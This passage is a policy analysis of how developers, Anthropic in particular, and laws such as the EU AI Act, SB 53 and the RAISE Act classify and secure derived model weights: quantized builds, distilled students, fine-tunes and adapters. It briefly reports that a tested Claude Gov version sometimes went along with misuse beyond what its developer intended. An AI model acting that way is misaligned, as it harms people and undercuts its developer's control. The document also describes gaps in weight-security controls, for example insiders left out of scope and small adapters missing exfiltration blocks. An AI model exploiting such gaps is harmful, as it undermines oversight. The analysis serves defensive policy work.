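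A developer can prepare for theft by fingerprinting a model, which means training it to give a secret reply to a secret prompt. *CTCC* (2025) reports that several such fingerprints worked nearly as well at 8 and 4 bits as at 16. The developer has to add fingerprints to the weights before a theft, so every version it makes needs them.

These tests all work better for checking a particular suspect model than for searching the internet. Hugging Face had about 2.9 million model pages in July 2026. A test with a false-alarm rate of 1.5% would wrongly flag more than 40,000 of them.

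### Detecting distillation

Weight comparison cannot detect distillation into a student model that has its own starting weights, so the evidence has to come from how the student writes. Zhu and colleagues define such a student as independent of its teacher, and Thakur and Khoury used distilled students as examples of unrelated models.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself. They collect text from several possible teachers and calculate, for each teacher,

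score = average log-probability under the suspect − average log-probability under the earlier version

The teacher whose text gained the most is the most likely source. In controlled experiments, the method ranked the correct teacher first almost every time, in one case after the student had trained on only 32 examples.

It was less reliable at deciding whether any distillation had taken place. It detected 13 of 19 students, including all 12 taught by reasoning models but only one of the seven taught by ordinary models. It detected six of seven published models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, the method never identified another model as the teacher if they had tuned it on the true teacher's other students. Otherwise, it did so in 5 of 19 cases.

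The method also failed completely when it had only the teacher's final answers without the reasoning. This is a serious problem for an outside auditor, who cannot see a closed teacher's full reasoning, but not for the teacher's developer. The developer still needs access to the suspect model's probabilities and an earlier version of that model, and a rival may not provide either.

In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs only a model's ordinary replies. It counts patterns of grammar, such as an adjective followed by a noun and a verb, and ignores the words themselves. They tested it on 12 models that other people had trained further after distillation from DeepSeek-R1. It traced all 12 to R1 with each of four sets of questions, and correctly found no link to R1 in the two models from before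 the distillation. These results are good, but the sample was small and included only one teacher. A correct match also identifies the source of some training text, not how much dangerous ability the student gained.

### Keeping fewer copies

Once a developer deletes a copy, it no longer has to guard, find or test it. In the example, three changes would remove most of the 180 stored sets. The last column adds up the leak risks of the copies, at 0.1% each. This sum is an upper limit on the chance that at least one copy leaks, whether or not the leaks are independent.

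| Cumulative change | Stored sets | Most the yearly risk could be |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 18% |
| Serve only the 4-bit builds, and keep each 16-bit original in two archives | 96 | 9.6% |
| Retire one of the three versions | 64 | 6.4% |
| Serve from five sites instead of ten | 34 | 3.4% |

Reducing the number of formats is probably the easiest of these, since customers would notice little difference between a good 4-bit build and the original. Dropping a whole hardware platform would also help, but Anthropic said in April that computing power was a constraint across the industry, and few developers could give up a supply of chips just to have fewer files to protect. None of these reductions would lower the risk much if a badly guarded copy remained, so a developer should start with the least protected copies.

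Expiry dates work well for checkpoints, test versions and other files with a temporary purpose. The developer sets a date when it creates the file, and the storage system deletes the file on that date unless a named person renews it. Without an expiry date, someone has to remember the file and decide to delete it. A reduced-refusal version made for a month of tests might expire a week after the tests end. Investigators or courts may need some files for longer, and the developer can move those to an archive that only a few people can open.

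Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the storage system's index, and the data stays until something overwrites it. Backups and duplicates at other sites also survive. It is more dependable to encrypt each stored set of weights with its own key from the start. Destroying every copy of that key then makes all the encrypted copies unreadable at once, including those on forgotten backup tapes. Copies that someone decrypted and saved elsewhere remain readable.

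To verify a deletion, the developer can look up the file's locations in the register, confirm that each is empty, and search the rest of its network for the hash. It should also compare weights, because the hash search will miss a quantized build or a fine-tuned copy. Bin Adil and Aamir's program takes about two minutes to sample a 7-billion-parameter model over an ordinary internet connection, so a company could plausibly check all its stored models this way. Deleting the 16-bit original achieves very little if a 4-bit build of it is still running at ten sites, and the lineage record shows which remaining files still contain what the developer meant to remove.

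## How developers' policies assign derived models to tiers

A lineage record shows which model a file came from. A security policy can use this information to sort models into *tiers*, which determine the protections each model receives. The hard part is choosing a rule that puts each derived model in the right tier.

### Three rules for choosing a tier

Under the simplest rule, *inheritance*, the parent's tier passes down to everything made from it:

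tier of the file = tier of its parent

Under a second rule, the developer tests each model and places it by what it can do. Let w again be the best score anyone could reach by training the file further in a dangerous skill. The file then needs the higher tier if

w + m ≥ L

where L is the score at which that tier begins and m is a safety margin for whatever the tests missed.

A third rule ends protection at the public baseline. The developer guards a file only while

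w of the file > w of the best public model

The six test cases come out quite differently under the three rules:

| File | Inheritance | Testing | Public baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit serving build | Right tier | Right tier, but the tests mostly repeat the parent's | Guarded until open models catch up |
| Small distilled model | Too high if it learned nothing dangerous | Right tier, if testers also train it further | Possibly unguarded from the first day |
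| Reduced-refusal version | Right tier for the weights, nothing extra for access | Right tier for the weights, nothing extra for access | Unguarded as soon as the parent is |
| Customer fine-tune | Right tier for the model, nothing extra for the letters | Right tier for the model, nothing extra for the letters | Letters exposed once the model is outdated |
| Adapter alone | Too high while the base model is secure | Too low, because it can do nothing alone | Too low, for the same reason |
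| Small misuse classifier | Higher than its abilities justify | Too low, because it reveals gaps in the defences | Too low, for the same reason |

Inheritance takes little work and needs no tests, but it may over-protect the distilled model, the adapter and the classifier. It also under-protects a file that is more dangerous than its parent. If a security company fine-tunes a low-tier model on its collection of working attacks, the result stays in the low tier. If a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a low-tier model, and rounding the weights to 4 bits brings some of it back, the 4-bit build also stays in the low tier.

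Testing works best for the distilled model, because what it learned can't be inferred from its size or its parent model. But a test measures only what a file can do when someone runs it, so developers have to test the adapter together with its base model, and no capability test will detect a claimant's diagnosis in the insurer's fine-tune.

The public baseline rule saves the most effort, but it also misses the most risks. It ignores private data, and it lets protection fall whenever open models improve, no matter how dangerous the ability is. It is more useful as a reason to review a file's tier than to stop guarding the file.

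A developer can combine the rules by starting each file at its parent's tier, then moving it down or up based on tests. Anthropic has published enough about its models to show how this works in practice.

### Anthropic's two levels of protection

Anthropic names its tiers after AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes ASL-2 as baseline protection for models whose abilities do not yet require more. ASL-3 is for models that, if people had full access to them, could give meaningful help with the company's priority threats, such as making biological weapons.

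| | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Against misuse | Usage rules, training to refuse, checks on fine-tuning, a way to report problems | Classifiers that block dangerous answers as the model writes them, vetting of exempt users, rewards for finding weaknesses |
| Against theft | Baseline security | Enhanced security that should make theft difficult for most attackers |

Anthropic's report covers derived models in one sentence, an inheritance rule that gives every derivative of a model that model's designation. The designation comes from a table of safeguards against misuse, but it also affects how weights are stored, because Anthropic applies its enhanced security to the weights of any model that requires ASL-3 safeguards.

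New commercial models get their tier from tests instead. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3, though it could for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Since then, it has required ASL-3 for any model with general abilities similar to or greater than Opus 4's. It judges this mainly from automated tests and reserves expensive trials with human participants for models below the frontier, where the right tier is less obvious.

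Models with the same designation can have different safeguards. Claude Gov, the version with fewer refusals for classified government work, inherits ASL-3 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 but can run without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic relies instead on users' security clearances and the government's isolated networks. It also deliberately exempts some ordinary customers from the classifiers, including up to 10,000 users at one life sciences company. The Next Web reported a separate, unintended failure in which the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. Someone therefore still has to check whether a model has the protection that its tier indicates.

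### Attackers outside ASL-3, and the listed controls

Anthropic designed ASL-3 security to stop most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. It explicitly does not aim to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders". The last term is broader than it sounds, because it means any insider who has lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access to them.

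Derived models probably enlarge that group. Each new version needs people to build, test and serve it, and some of those people will need access to systems that process weights.

Anthropic excluded these insiders in May 2025. It says in the policy's changelog that the weapons threat depends on many people having an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft is. It also says that relatively few employees could steal a model. The first point is reasonable if the thief keeps the weights private, but an insider who posted them online would give many people an unguarded model at once.

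The February report lists ten notable controls, which fall into four groups:

| Purpose | Controls |
|---|---|
| Restrict who gets access | A second employee approves each request; staff log in with hardware keys; privileged cloud users log in again every hour |
| Restrict devices and connections | Only approved company devices can reach systems holding weights; staff devices run only approved software; sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved networks |
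| Restrict where weights can go | Limits on outgoing data; blocks on writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter |
| Contain and notice intruders | Separate networks for systems of different sensitivity; central logs with automatic alerts |

Several of these controls work only if the company's systems recognise a file as sensitive. A block on copying weights to outside storage may miss a small adapter that a researcher saved among ordinary experiment results.

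Anthropic's October 2024 plans, which remain on its policy web page (Anthropic, 2026), included two further measures that would help protect derived models. The company planned to give researchers convenient tools that do not expose the weights directly, which would make it harder to create an unrecorded copy. It also planned to plant decoys, including fake model weights, and watch for anyone who opened them. The February list mentions neither measure, but it covers only notable controls, so Anthropic may still use both.

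### The February inventory

An appendix to the February report categorizes the models that Anthropic ran for customers or internally. The tiers marked "inherited" below follow from the one-sentence rule.

| Category | Tier | Capability, according to Anthropic | Check of the model's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ASL-3 | The company's best model at the time | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ASL-3 | Below Opus 4.6 | Yes |
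| Claude Haiku 4.5 | ASL-2 | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Yes |
| Older commercial models | Some ASL-3, some ASL-2 | All below Opus 4.6 | Varies |
| Claude Gov | ASL-3 for the version based on Sonnet 4.5 (inherited) | "Presumably similar to underlying base models" | Only the version based on Sonnet 4.5 |
| Other fine-tuned models | ASL-2 (inherited) | "Presumably similar to underlying base models" | Not evaluated |
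| Internal models | Depends on the parent (inherited) | None above Opus 4.6 | The most relevant one |
| Small models for narrow jobs, such as classifiers | Not given | Far below the main commercial models | Not evaluated |

For the fine-tuned models, "not evaluated" means that nobody had tested whether they behave as intended. "Presumably" in the neighbouring column suggests that nobody had measured their abilities either. The assumption about their abilities is usually sound, since fine-tuning on a few thousand claims letters, for example, teaches a model nothing about viruses. It is weakest for models fine-tuned on technical material.

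In February, having fine-tuned models inherit their base model's tier placed little extra burden on Anthropic. Only Claude Gov and some internal versions would have inherited ASL-3. The most capable base for the other fine-tuned models was Haiku 4.5, an ASL-2 model, so none of them needed the stronger protection.

Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76 on one of Anthropic's virology tests, where ASL-3 begins at 0.80, so there was some risk that a version fine-tuned on biology would reach the threshold. However, the best ASL-2 score on a second virology test was only 0.635. Anthropic filters customers' training data for harmful content and runs automated tests to check that fine-tuning has not weakened the model's refusals, but those tests would not reveal an increase in ability. It also switches these checks off in a very limited number of cases that it considers especially low-risk.

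The inventory has no separate rows for quantized builds or distilled students. A 4-bit build of Opus 4.6 presumably counts as Opus 4.6, which would give it the right tier. The tier for students is less clear, because the one-sentence rule leaves open whether a model trained on another model's answers is a "derivative" of it.

### Changes since February

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, issued in July 2026, contains no explicit rule for derived models, and none of its five changes concerns them. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research, narrowed the group of employees who must receive completely unredacted risk reports, and let each report describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. It also promised to disclose when it has removed material from a public report, and allowed several outside reviewers to divide a report among them.

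But the February rule should still apply. Under the policy, Anthropic must either keep to the protections a risk report describes or track and report any noteworthy change to them.

The August risk report made at least one row of the inventory out of date. In February, no internal model was more capable than Opus 4.6, the best model on sale. By July, according to thezvi, Anthropic had an internal "Model 2" that was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. On a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did not intend to release Model 2. A policy that assigned tiers only at release would therefore have left Model 2, probably the company's most valuable file, without a tier.

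This matters more now that releases have slowed. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Its engineers can still compress, distil and fine-tune unreleased models. Anthropic's risk reports must cover an unreleased model only if it could pose significantly greater risks from misbehaviour or automated research than the models in earlier reports. An internal version that refuses fewer requests might not meet that condition, although a thief would gain as much from it as from the public version.

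### The CB-1 label

Anthropic now also labels models by what they can do. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) uses *CB-1* for a model that could give people with only basic technical training significant help in producing a chemical or biological weapon that already exists. CB-2 is a higher threshold, for new weapons of this kind. ASL-3 describes a model's protections, so a model can be labelled both CB-1 and ASL-3. For example, Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 abilities and gives it ASL-3 protections.

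Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model from September 2026, also has the CB-1 label. The Hub's summary covers only its safeguards against misuse, but the policy's plan for models at this threshold also covers weight security. Claude Haiku 5.5, the small model released in October, is CB-1 as well, whereas eight months earlier the newest Haiku was an ASL-2 model. If Anthropic lets customers fine-tune Haiku 5.5, every version they make will inherit the higher tier, and the inheritance rule will become much more demanding to follow.

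According to the Hub, the training data for both models included text generated by other models. The Hub does not name those models or give the amount of text, so neither model was necessarily distilled from a larger Claude. Anthropic chose each model's label by testing the model and comparing its results with those of other models, rather than basing it on a parent model's label.

The tests on Haiku 5.5 were all automated because the model is not at the frontier. Relying on automated tests is reasonable when the result is a high tier, because the developer can protect a model that looks dangerous without testing it further. More extensive testing is necessary only to conclude that a model is safe enough for less protection.

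Anthropic did draw one conclusion of that kind. Because its stronger models do not reach CB-2, it concluded that Haiku 5.5 does not either. But Haiku 5.5 did better than Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences. The conclusion is probably still right, because Haiku 5.5 was poor at using those predictions to design new sequences, but the result shows that a smaller model can beat larger ones at a particular skill.

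### A threshold that no single file can meet

Some thresholds are difficult to apply to an individual model file. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means two years of ordinary progress in one, so if better methods and more computing normally multiply a model's "effective" scale by 9 in a year, doubling the pace would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). Testing a single set of weights can't detect this doubling, because it is a change in the company's rate of progress.

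According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but together they leave the tier of any particular file unclear.

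The policy recommends much stronger security across the industry, roughly RAND's SL4, for models that can dramatically speed up a company's research. A workable rule is that a derived model inherits the original's tier if it keeps this capability. A 4-bit build will keep it and so needs the stronger protection, but a small misuse classifier made from the same model does not need it.

Outside reviewers may also disagree with the developer about the parent's tier, and if derived models inherit that tier, any mistake in it is repeated in all of them. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the research section of the August report with access to non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that, contrary to Anthropic's judgement, they had already crossed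 an early warning threshold.

Developers can also change a threshold while the model files stay the same. Anthropic reworded its threshold for new biological weapons in May and the one for automated research in July. thezvi expects AI companies to adjust a threshold, or find a way around it, whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. That may sometimes be sensible, but it weakens the original promise. A lineage record should therefore include the policy version the developer used to choose the tier, so that someone can review the file when the threshold changes.

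### What OpenAI, Google and Meta have done

Other developers have followed different rules in their releases. OpenAI used a form of inheritance when it applied gpt-oss's worst-case results to the content-classification models built from it. Google tested its distilled Gemma 3 models directly. Meta published Llama 4 Maverick but not the teacher model it was distilled from, so the student did not inherit the teacher's limits.

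These decisions were about particular releases, and a company can make a sensible decision about one release without having a written rule for the next. To see if there is a rule, a reader can check whether the policy's definition of a model includes fine-tuned, distilled and compressed versions, and whether protection begins when someone saves the file or only when the company releases it. The policy should also specify which changes to a model require new tests. If a policy doesn't mention derived models, the company may regard them as the same as the parent model, or it may not have considered them. Security would be very different in those two cases, so a regulator should ask the company which is true.

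### Evidence for a lower tier

Before guarding a derived model less strictly than its parent, a developer should test the derived model in the form in which it will be stored. Results from the parent or from a 16-bit version are not enough. The tests should cover each dangerous ability separately, with refusals removed.

Anthropic's comparison of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 gives an idea of what good evidence looks like. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The internet-only group scored 25%, and Anthropic had set its ASL-3 threshold at 2.8 times that group's score, or 70%.

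| Model | Score | Range | Is the whole range below 70%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 50% to 76% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 31% to 53% | Yes |

Opus 4's average was below the threshold, but not all of its range was, which helps explain why Anthropic could not rule out ASL-3. Sonnet 4's entire range was at least 17 points below the threshold. These margins are less certain than they look because the calculation treats the internet-only score as exact. Anthropic also used other evidence, including three days of questioning by biosecurity experts from the consulting firm Deloitte, who found Sonnet 4 clearly less helpful than Opus 4.

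This trial measured what the models could do without safeguards, but a thief can also train a stolen model further. So the developer should repeat at least the cheaper tests after worst-case fine-tuning and base the tier on the results.

The safety margin is the hardest part to justify with numbers. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and a dangerous threshold. In 2024, the company found that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish such a buffer, and that its methods could not confidently predict one. It replaced the number with informal estimates of how further research would improve a model's performance. Anthropic said the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

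That is a legitimate reason to drop a precise number, but without one a lower tier is harder to defend. If a developer can't reliably calculate the margin, it should lower a file's tier only when the gap is wide, as it was for Sonnet 4 in the weapons trial. A score of 0.76 against a threshold of 0.80 is too close to justify a lower tier. Some tests can no longer show a gap. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning models now score too near the top for the tests to distinguish between them.

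Margins also shrink over time, because better training methods let people get more out of an old model. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic reassessed its models after six months of such improvements had accumulated, or sooner if scale had grown fourfold. A derived model's assignment to a lower tier could have a similar review date.

A derived model that is harmless in itself may still help someone rebuild its parent, so the last piece of evidence is how much it helps. The developer can give a test team the file, along with anything else a thief could plausibly obtain, and measure how much of the parent's ability the team recovers. This additional material includes query access to the full model if the derived model is missing layers, or several other versions made from the same base if it is a merged customer version. If having the file makes rebuilding the parent much easier, the derived model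 should stay in the parent's tier.

Anthropic once treated distillation as a threat to both ASL-2 and ASL-3 models. In October 2024 it dropped its commitment to defend ASL-2 models against distillation because they had not reached the threshold for dangerous capabilities. That reasoning works if only the ASL-2 model is at risk, but it would not justify weaker protection for a small model that could help an outsider copy a more capable one.

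### The cost of testing every version

One objection is that no company could do all this for every file. The imaginary developer has 18 distinct builds of its large model, and a busy provider may have a thousand adapters. Trials with human participants take days and need expert graders. If each new adapter required such a trial, customers would wait months even for an adapter that writes claims letters.

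Developers can argue that they don't need to test similar models one by one. Anthropic's policy allows its risk reports to assess similar models as a group, "with appropriate justification for any such groupings". The amount of justification should depend on the tier. If no member of the group has gained a new dangerous ability or contains something else that needs guarding, putting the whole group in the parent's tier needs very little justification, because the worst likely result is wasted effort. Putting a group in a lower tier requires evidence about its most dangerous member.

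Testing a random sample is a poor way to find that member. Suppose 100 of a provider's 1,000 adapters make the base model dangerous, and it tests 30 chosen at random. The chance that all 30 are harmless is about

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

Thirty clean results would make it unlikely that as many as 100 adapters are dangerous, but 20 could easily be. The chance of missing all 20 would be about 0.98³⁰, or 55%.

The provider can do better by using the lineage records to separate the insurer's adapter, trained on letters, from a vaccine maker's, trained on laboratory notebooks. It can then test every adapter whose training data involve biology, chemistry or hacking, and assess the rest as a group by testing a few. Those few should be the hardest cases, such as the adapters with the most technical data or the longest training.

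Anthropic assessed the behavior of the Claude Gov version based on Sonnet 4.5 and recorded that of the other versions as unknown. The tested version sometimes went along with misuse beyond what Anthropic had intended, so it was not safe to assume that the untested versions behaved as well as the models they were derived from. Reducing refusals, however, adds little to what someone could do with stolen weights. A group of derived models can therefore share a storage tier based on one member's tests and still need separate checks before anyone uses them.

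## How laws and codes define derived models

If a law's definition of a model doesn't cover a derived version, the law does nothing to protect that version, however dangerous it is. Only a legislature or regulator can amend the definition, whereas a developer can rewrite its own policy. The relevant rules as of December 2026 are the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

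All three classify models mainly by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. The guidelines on the AI Act from the European Commission (2025) give a common estimate for models that use every weight on every token:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training the imaginary developer's trillion-parameter parent model on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above every threshold in these laws.

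### The EU's security commitment

The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The company that puts such a model on the EU market, its *provider*, has to keep it adequately secure. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply.

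The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to meet this duty. Under Commitment 6, a company that signs must protect its models and the physical infrastructure holding them, so that the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release are acceptable. Each company decides which attackers it aims to stop, taking its models' capabilities into account, and may add protection in stages as a model becomes more capable. The required measures include the register of weight locations.

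Commitment 6 does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. For other models, it lasts until the weights are available for download or the company has securely deleted them.

The exemption is a version of the public baseline rule, and it removes only the Code's commitment. The AI Act has no matching exemption from its own security duty, and according to the Code's introduction, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

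### Worse on average but better at biology

The Code's commitment gives no method for deciding whether one model is inferior to another. Suppose a developer compares one of its files with two public models and gets these scores:

| | General ability | Biology | Hacking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's file | 70 | 85 | 60 | 72 |
| Public model A | 80 | 75 | 75 | 77 |
| Public model B | 65 | 90 | 50 | 68 |

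If "inferior" refers to the average, the file is exempt, because model A is better. If one public model has to be better in every area, the file is not exempt, because A is worse at biology and B is worse at everything else. A developer might also compare the file with the best public model in each dangerous area. The file would then be exempt, because B is better at biology and A is better at hacking.

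Comparing models by average performance is easiest, and because the best open models are only months behind the closed ones, it would soon exempt most of a developer's older files. But it would also exempt a file that was better than any public model at designing a virus, provided the file was bad enough at other things. That is hard to reconcile with the Code's rule of interpretation. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, signatories agree to read every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

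Comparing area by area makes more sense for security, because a thief gains little biological capability from the file if model B is free and better at biology. However, the phrase "at least one model" suggests that a single public model must be better in every area. That reading is also safer, since some attacks need several skills at once and a thief might struggle to combine two models. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a developer should claim the exemption only if one public model outperforms the file in every dangerous area when both are compared with refusals removed. A file that only equals the best public model is not inferior to it, so it stays covered.

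### When the duty ends

The Commission's guidelines use "model" broadly. Any development the provider does after starting a model's main training run is part of that model's lifecycle and does not create a new model. The provider therefore has the same duties for the 4-bit build, the safety-tuned version and the reduced-refusal version as for the parent. Deleting the 16-bit original does not end the commitment while a 4-bit build is still running.

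The same broad definition causes a problem when a developer publishes one version of a model. If a 4-bit build counts as the same model as the reduced-refusal version, publishing the build arguably ends the commitment to protect both. The Code also doesn't specify who has to make the weights available, so a thief who posted one build online might end the commitment for every other version. The sensible reading is that the commitment ends only for files that give outsiders nothing beyond what they can already download, but the Code doesn't include this limit.

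Distilled students are harder to classify. The guidelines list distillation and quantization among the techniques that make it difficult to tell where one model ends and another begins. A student that starts from random weights has its own main training run, which suggests that it is a separate model. But the guidelines also refer to the parent models used in distillation "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so a student could be either the same model as its parent or a separate one. If every student were the same model as its teacher, Google's release of Gemma 3 would have ended the commitment to protect the unpublished teacher, which nobody can have intended.

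### Counting a student's compute

If the student is a separate model, its own training compute determines whether the Act presumes systemic risk. Suppose the developer trains its 50-billion-parameter student from random weights on 15 trillion tokens, including 1 trillion generated by the parent. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one.

| Computing | Operations | Counts towards the student's total? |
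|---|---|---|
| Training the parent | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | No |
| Writing 1 trillion tokens with the parent | 2 × 10²⁴ | Yes, if the text is not public |
| Training the student | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Student's total | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | |

The total is below 10²⁵, so the presumption does not apply. If the developer had instead started the student from a trimmed copy of the parent's weights, the guidelines would count the parent's training too, and the total would be more than 1.8 × 10²⁶. The distinction makes some sense, because a trimmed copy may keep knowledge that a fresh student never learned. But the developers of two students with identical test scores could have different legal duties.

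The EU has two ways to cover a capable student that is below the compute threshold. Under the Act, a model that matches the most advanced ones counts as having systemic risk regardless of its compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Either route could miss a student that excels only at hacking. It is unclear whether such a model "matches" the most advanced ones, or whether it is "inferior" to a public one. With designation, the provider's duties start only when the Commission informs it.

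### When a customer becomes the provider

Different rules apply when someone other than the original provider changes a model. According to the Commission's guidelines, that person becomes the provider of the changed model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines suggest a numerical test for this:

compute used for the change > ⅓ × compute used to train the original

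The imaginary insurer's 5,000 letters come to about 2 million tokens. To pass the test by fine-tuning the parent, the insurer would have to train on more than 10 trillion tokens, or 5 million times as many. If a customer cannot find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model, the limit for changing a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

A customer who passes the limit with a systemic-risk model takes on the systemic-risk duties for the new version, including security. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently reach the limit and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. The limit is also a poor measure of danger, because removing a model's refusals or training it on working attacks takes very little compute but could change its risk significantly. Since the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still treat someone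 who makes a small but dangerous change as a new provider.

For an ordinary customer fine-tune, the practical question is who must protect the weights. When a customer tunes the model through the developer's service, the developer keeps control of the weights. The guidelines mention this control as an important factor in deciding who made the change, so the result is probably still the developer's model. An insurer that holds a copy in its own building does not become a provider, but the guidelines do not explain how far the developer's duty extends to a machine it doesn't control.

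These rules seem not to have changed in 2026. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates the guidelines to both 28 April and 18 July 2026. But it describes the same threshold as the 2025 text, so the dates are weak evidence of a revision. The EU amended the AI Act itself in July 2026, though none of the changes Mayer Brown lists redefines a model or its modification. Most concern high-risk uses, such as AI in recruitment. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

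### California's abandoned definition

SB 1047, a 2024 bill that came close to becoming law in California, explicitly addressed derived models. It applied to "covered models", which took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Its definition of a *covered model derivative* included an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy combined with other software, a copy modified after training other than by fine-tuning, and a copy fine-tuned with a limited amount of compute. A fine-tune that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million was itself a covered model.

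The bill would have required developers to protect the original model and any derivatives they controlled against sophisticated attackers. This would have covered the 4-bit build and the reduced-refusal version, but not a distilled student trained from random weights, because the bill defined every kind of derivative as a copy of the original. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly on the grounds that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it targeted.

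### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law has no separate category for derivatives, but the operation count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. For example, a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train becomes a frontier model if its developer adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning.

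A 4-bit version of a frontier model is still a frontier model, because rounding the weights does not reduce the compute used to train them. The student in the example is not a frontier model, even if the compute used to generate the parent's text counts towards its training total. A student built from pruned parent weights probably is one, because the developer made it by modifying an earlier model.

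SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by employees or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The law also does not define "unreleased". The natural reading is that a model's weights remain unreleased while customers can use it only through the company's servers, but a company could argue that releasing the product releases the model.

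Developers also decide when a new version needs its own public report. The law requires one for a "substantially modified" frontier model and leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it applies that term. A developer could therefore release many fine-tuned versions without reporting on any of them if it treats the changes as minor in its framework.

SB 53 treats public models differently from the EU Code. When assessing catastrophic risk, a developer may disregard information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer may therefore disregard a dangerous answer if it is already in a textbook, but not if the only other source is a downloadable model. This prevents each new model from seeming harmless because the last one was nearly as dangerous.

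SB 53 requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury, or leads to harm from a catastrophic risk. The European Commission's guidelines treat a serious security breach, including the theft of a model's weights, as reportable whether or not it causes harm. The EU rule is much more useful for stolen weights, because by the time anyone is hurt, it is too late to contain the copy.

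### New York's lost distillation clause

An early New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act defined two kinds of frontier model: one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and any model made from one of these by "knowledge distillation". The bill defined knowledge distillation as supervised training of a smaller model, using a larger model or its output, to give the smaller model "similar or equivalent capabilities".

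The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered a distilled model only if the compute for distilling it cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). To see what that condition would have excluded, suppose a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

| Way to make a 50-billion-parameter student | Operations | Approximate cost |
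|---|---|---|
| Train from random weights, with 1 trillion tokens from the parent | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | $9 million |
| Train an existing open model on 800,000 of the parent's answers | 9 × 10²¹ | $13,000 |

Both figures include the cost of generating the parent's text. The second student uses the same number of examples as DeepSeek's distilled models, at 5,000 tokens each. Even if its real cost were ten times higher, it would still be far below $5 million, yet DeepSeek's results show that this method can transfer considerable skill.

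The capability condition also had gaps. A student model that matched its teacher at hacking but was poor at everything else might not have counted as having "similar or equivalent" capabilities. Reinforcement learning with the teacher as a grader would probably not have counted as supervised training.

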